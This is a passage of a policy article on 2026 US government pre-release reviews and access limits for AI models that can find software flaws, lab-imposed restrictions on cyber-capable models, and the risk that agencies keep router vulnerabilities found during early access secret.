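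In 2026, the US government also began influencing who could use the models that find these flaws. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary review in which agencies can examine a model for up to 30 days before release. According to the June *Policy Pulse*, the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 27 June for "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". After two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company limited it to government-approved customers.

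Companies that want government contracts may face more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. But the controls were not a general ban. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was still blocked in late June, but its successor, Fable 5.2, was publicly available by November. Labs also restrict models on their own initiative. In September, Google offered Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber only to "trusted defenders", while OpenAI planned a programme to vet users of GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities. *Policy Pulse* noted that neither company had published its eligibility criteria.

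A small router maker is as unlikely to be on a government's list as on a lab's, and early government access could put it at a disadvantage. During those 30 days, an agency could use the model to look for flaws in routers and controllers before their makers can. The exemption for researchers' reports doesn't cover flaws the agency finds itself, so the equities board could decide to keep them secret. A lab that grants early access should ask the government to use the model only for safety testing, or to disclose any new flaws to the affected vendors.
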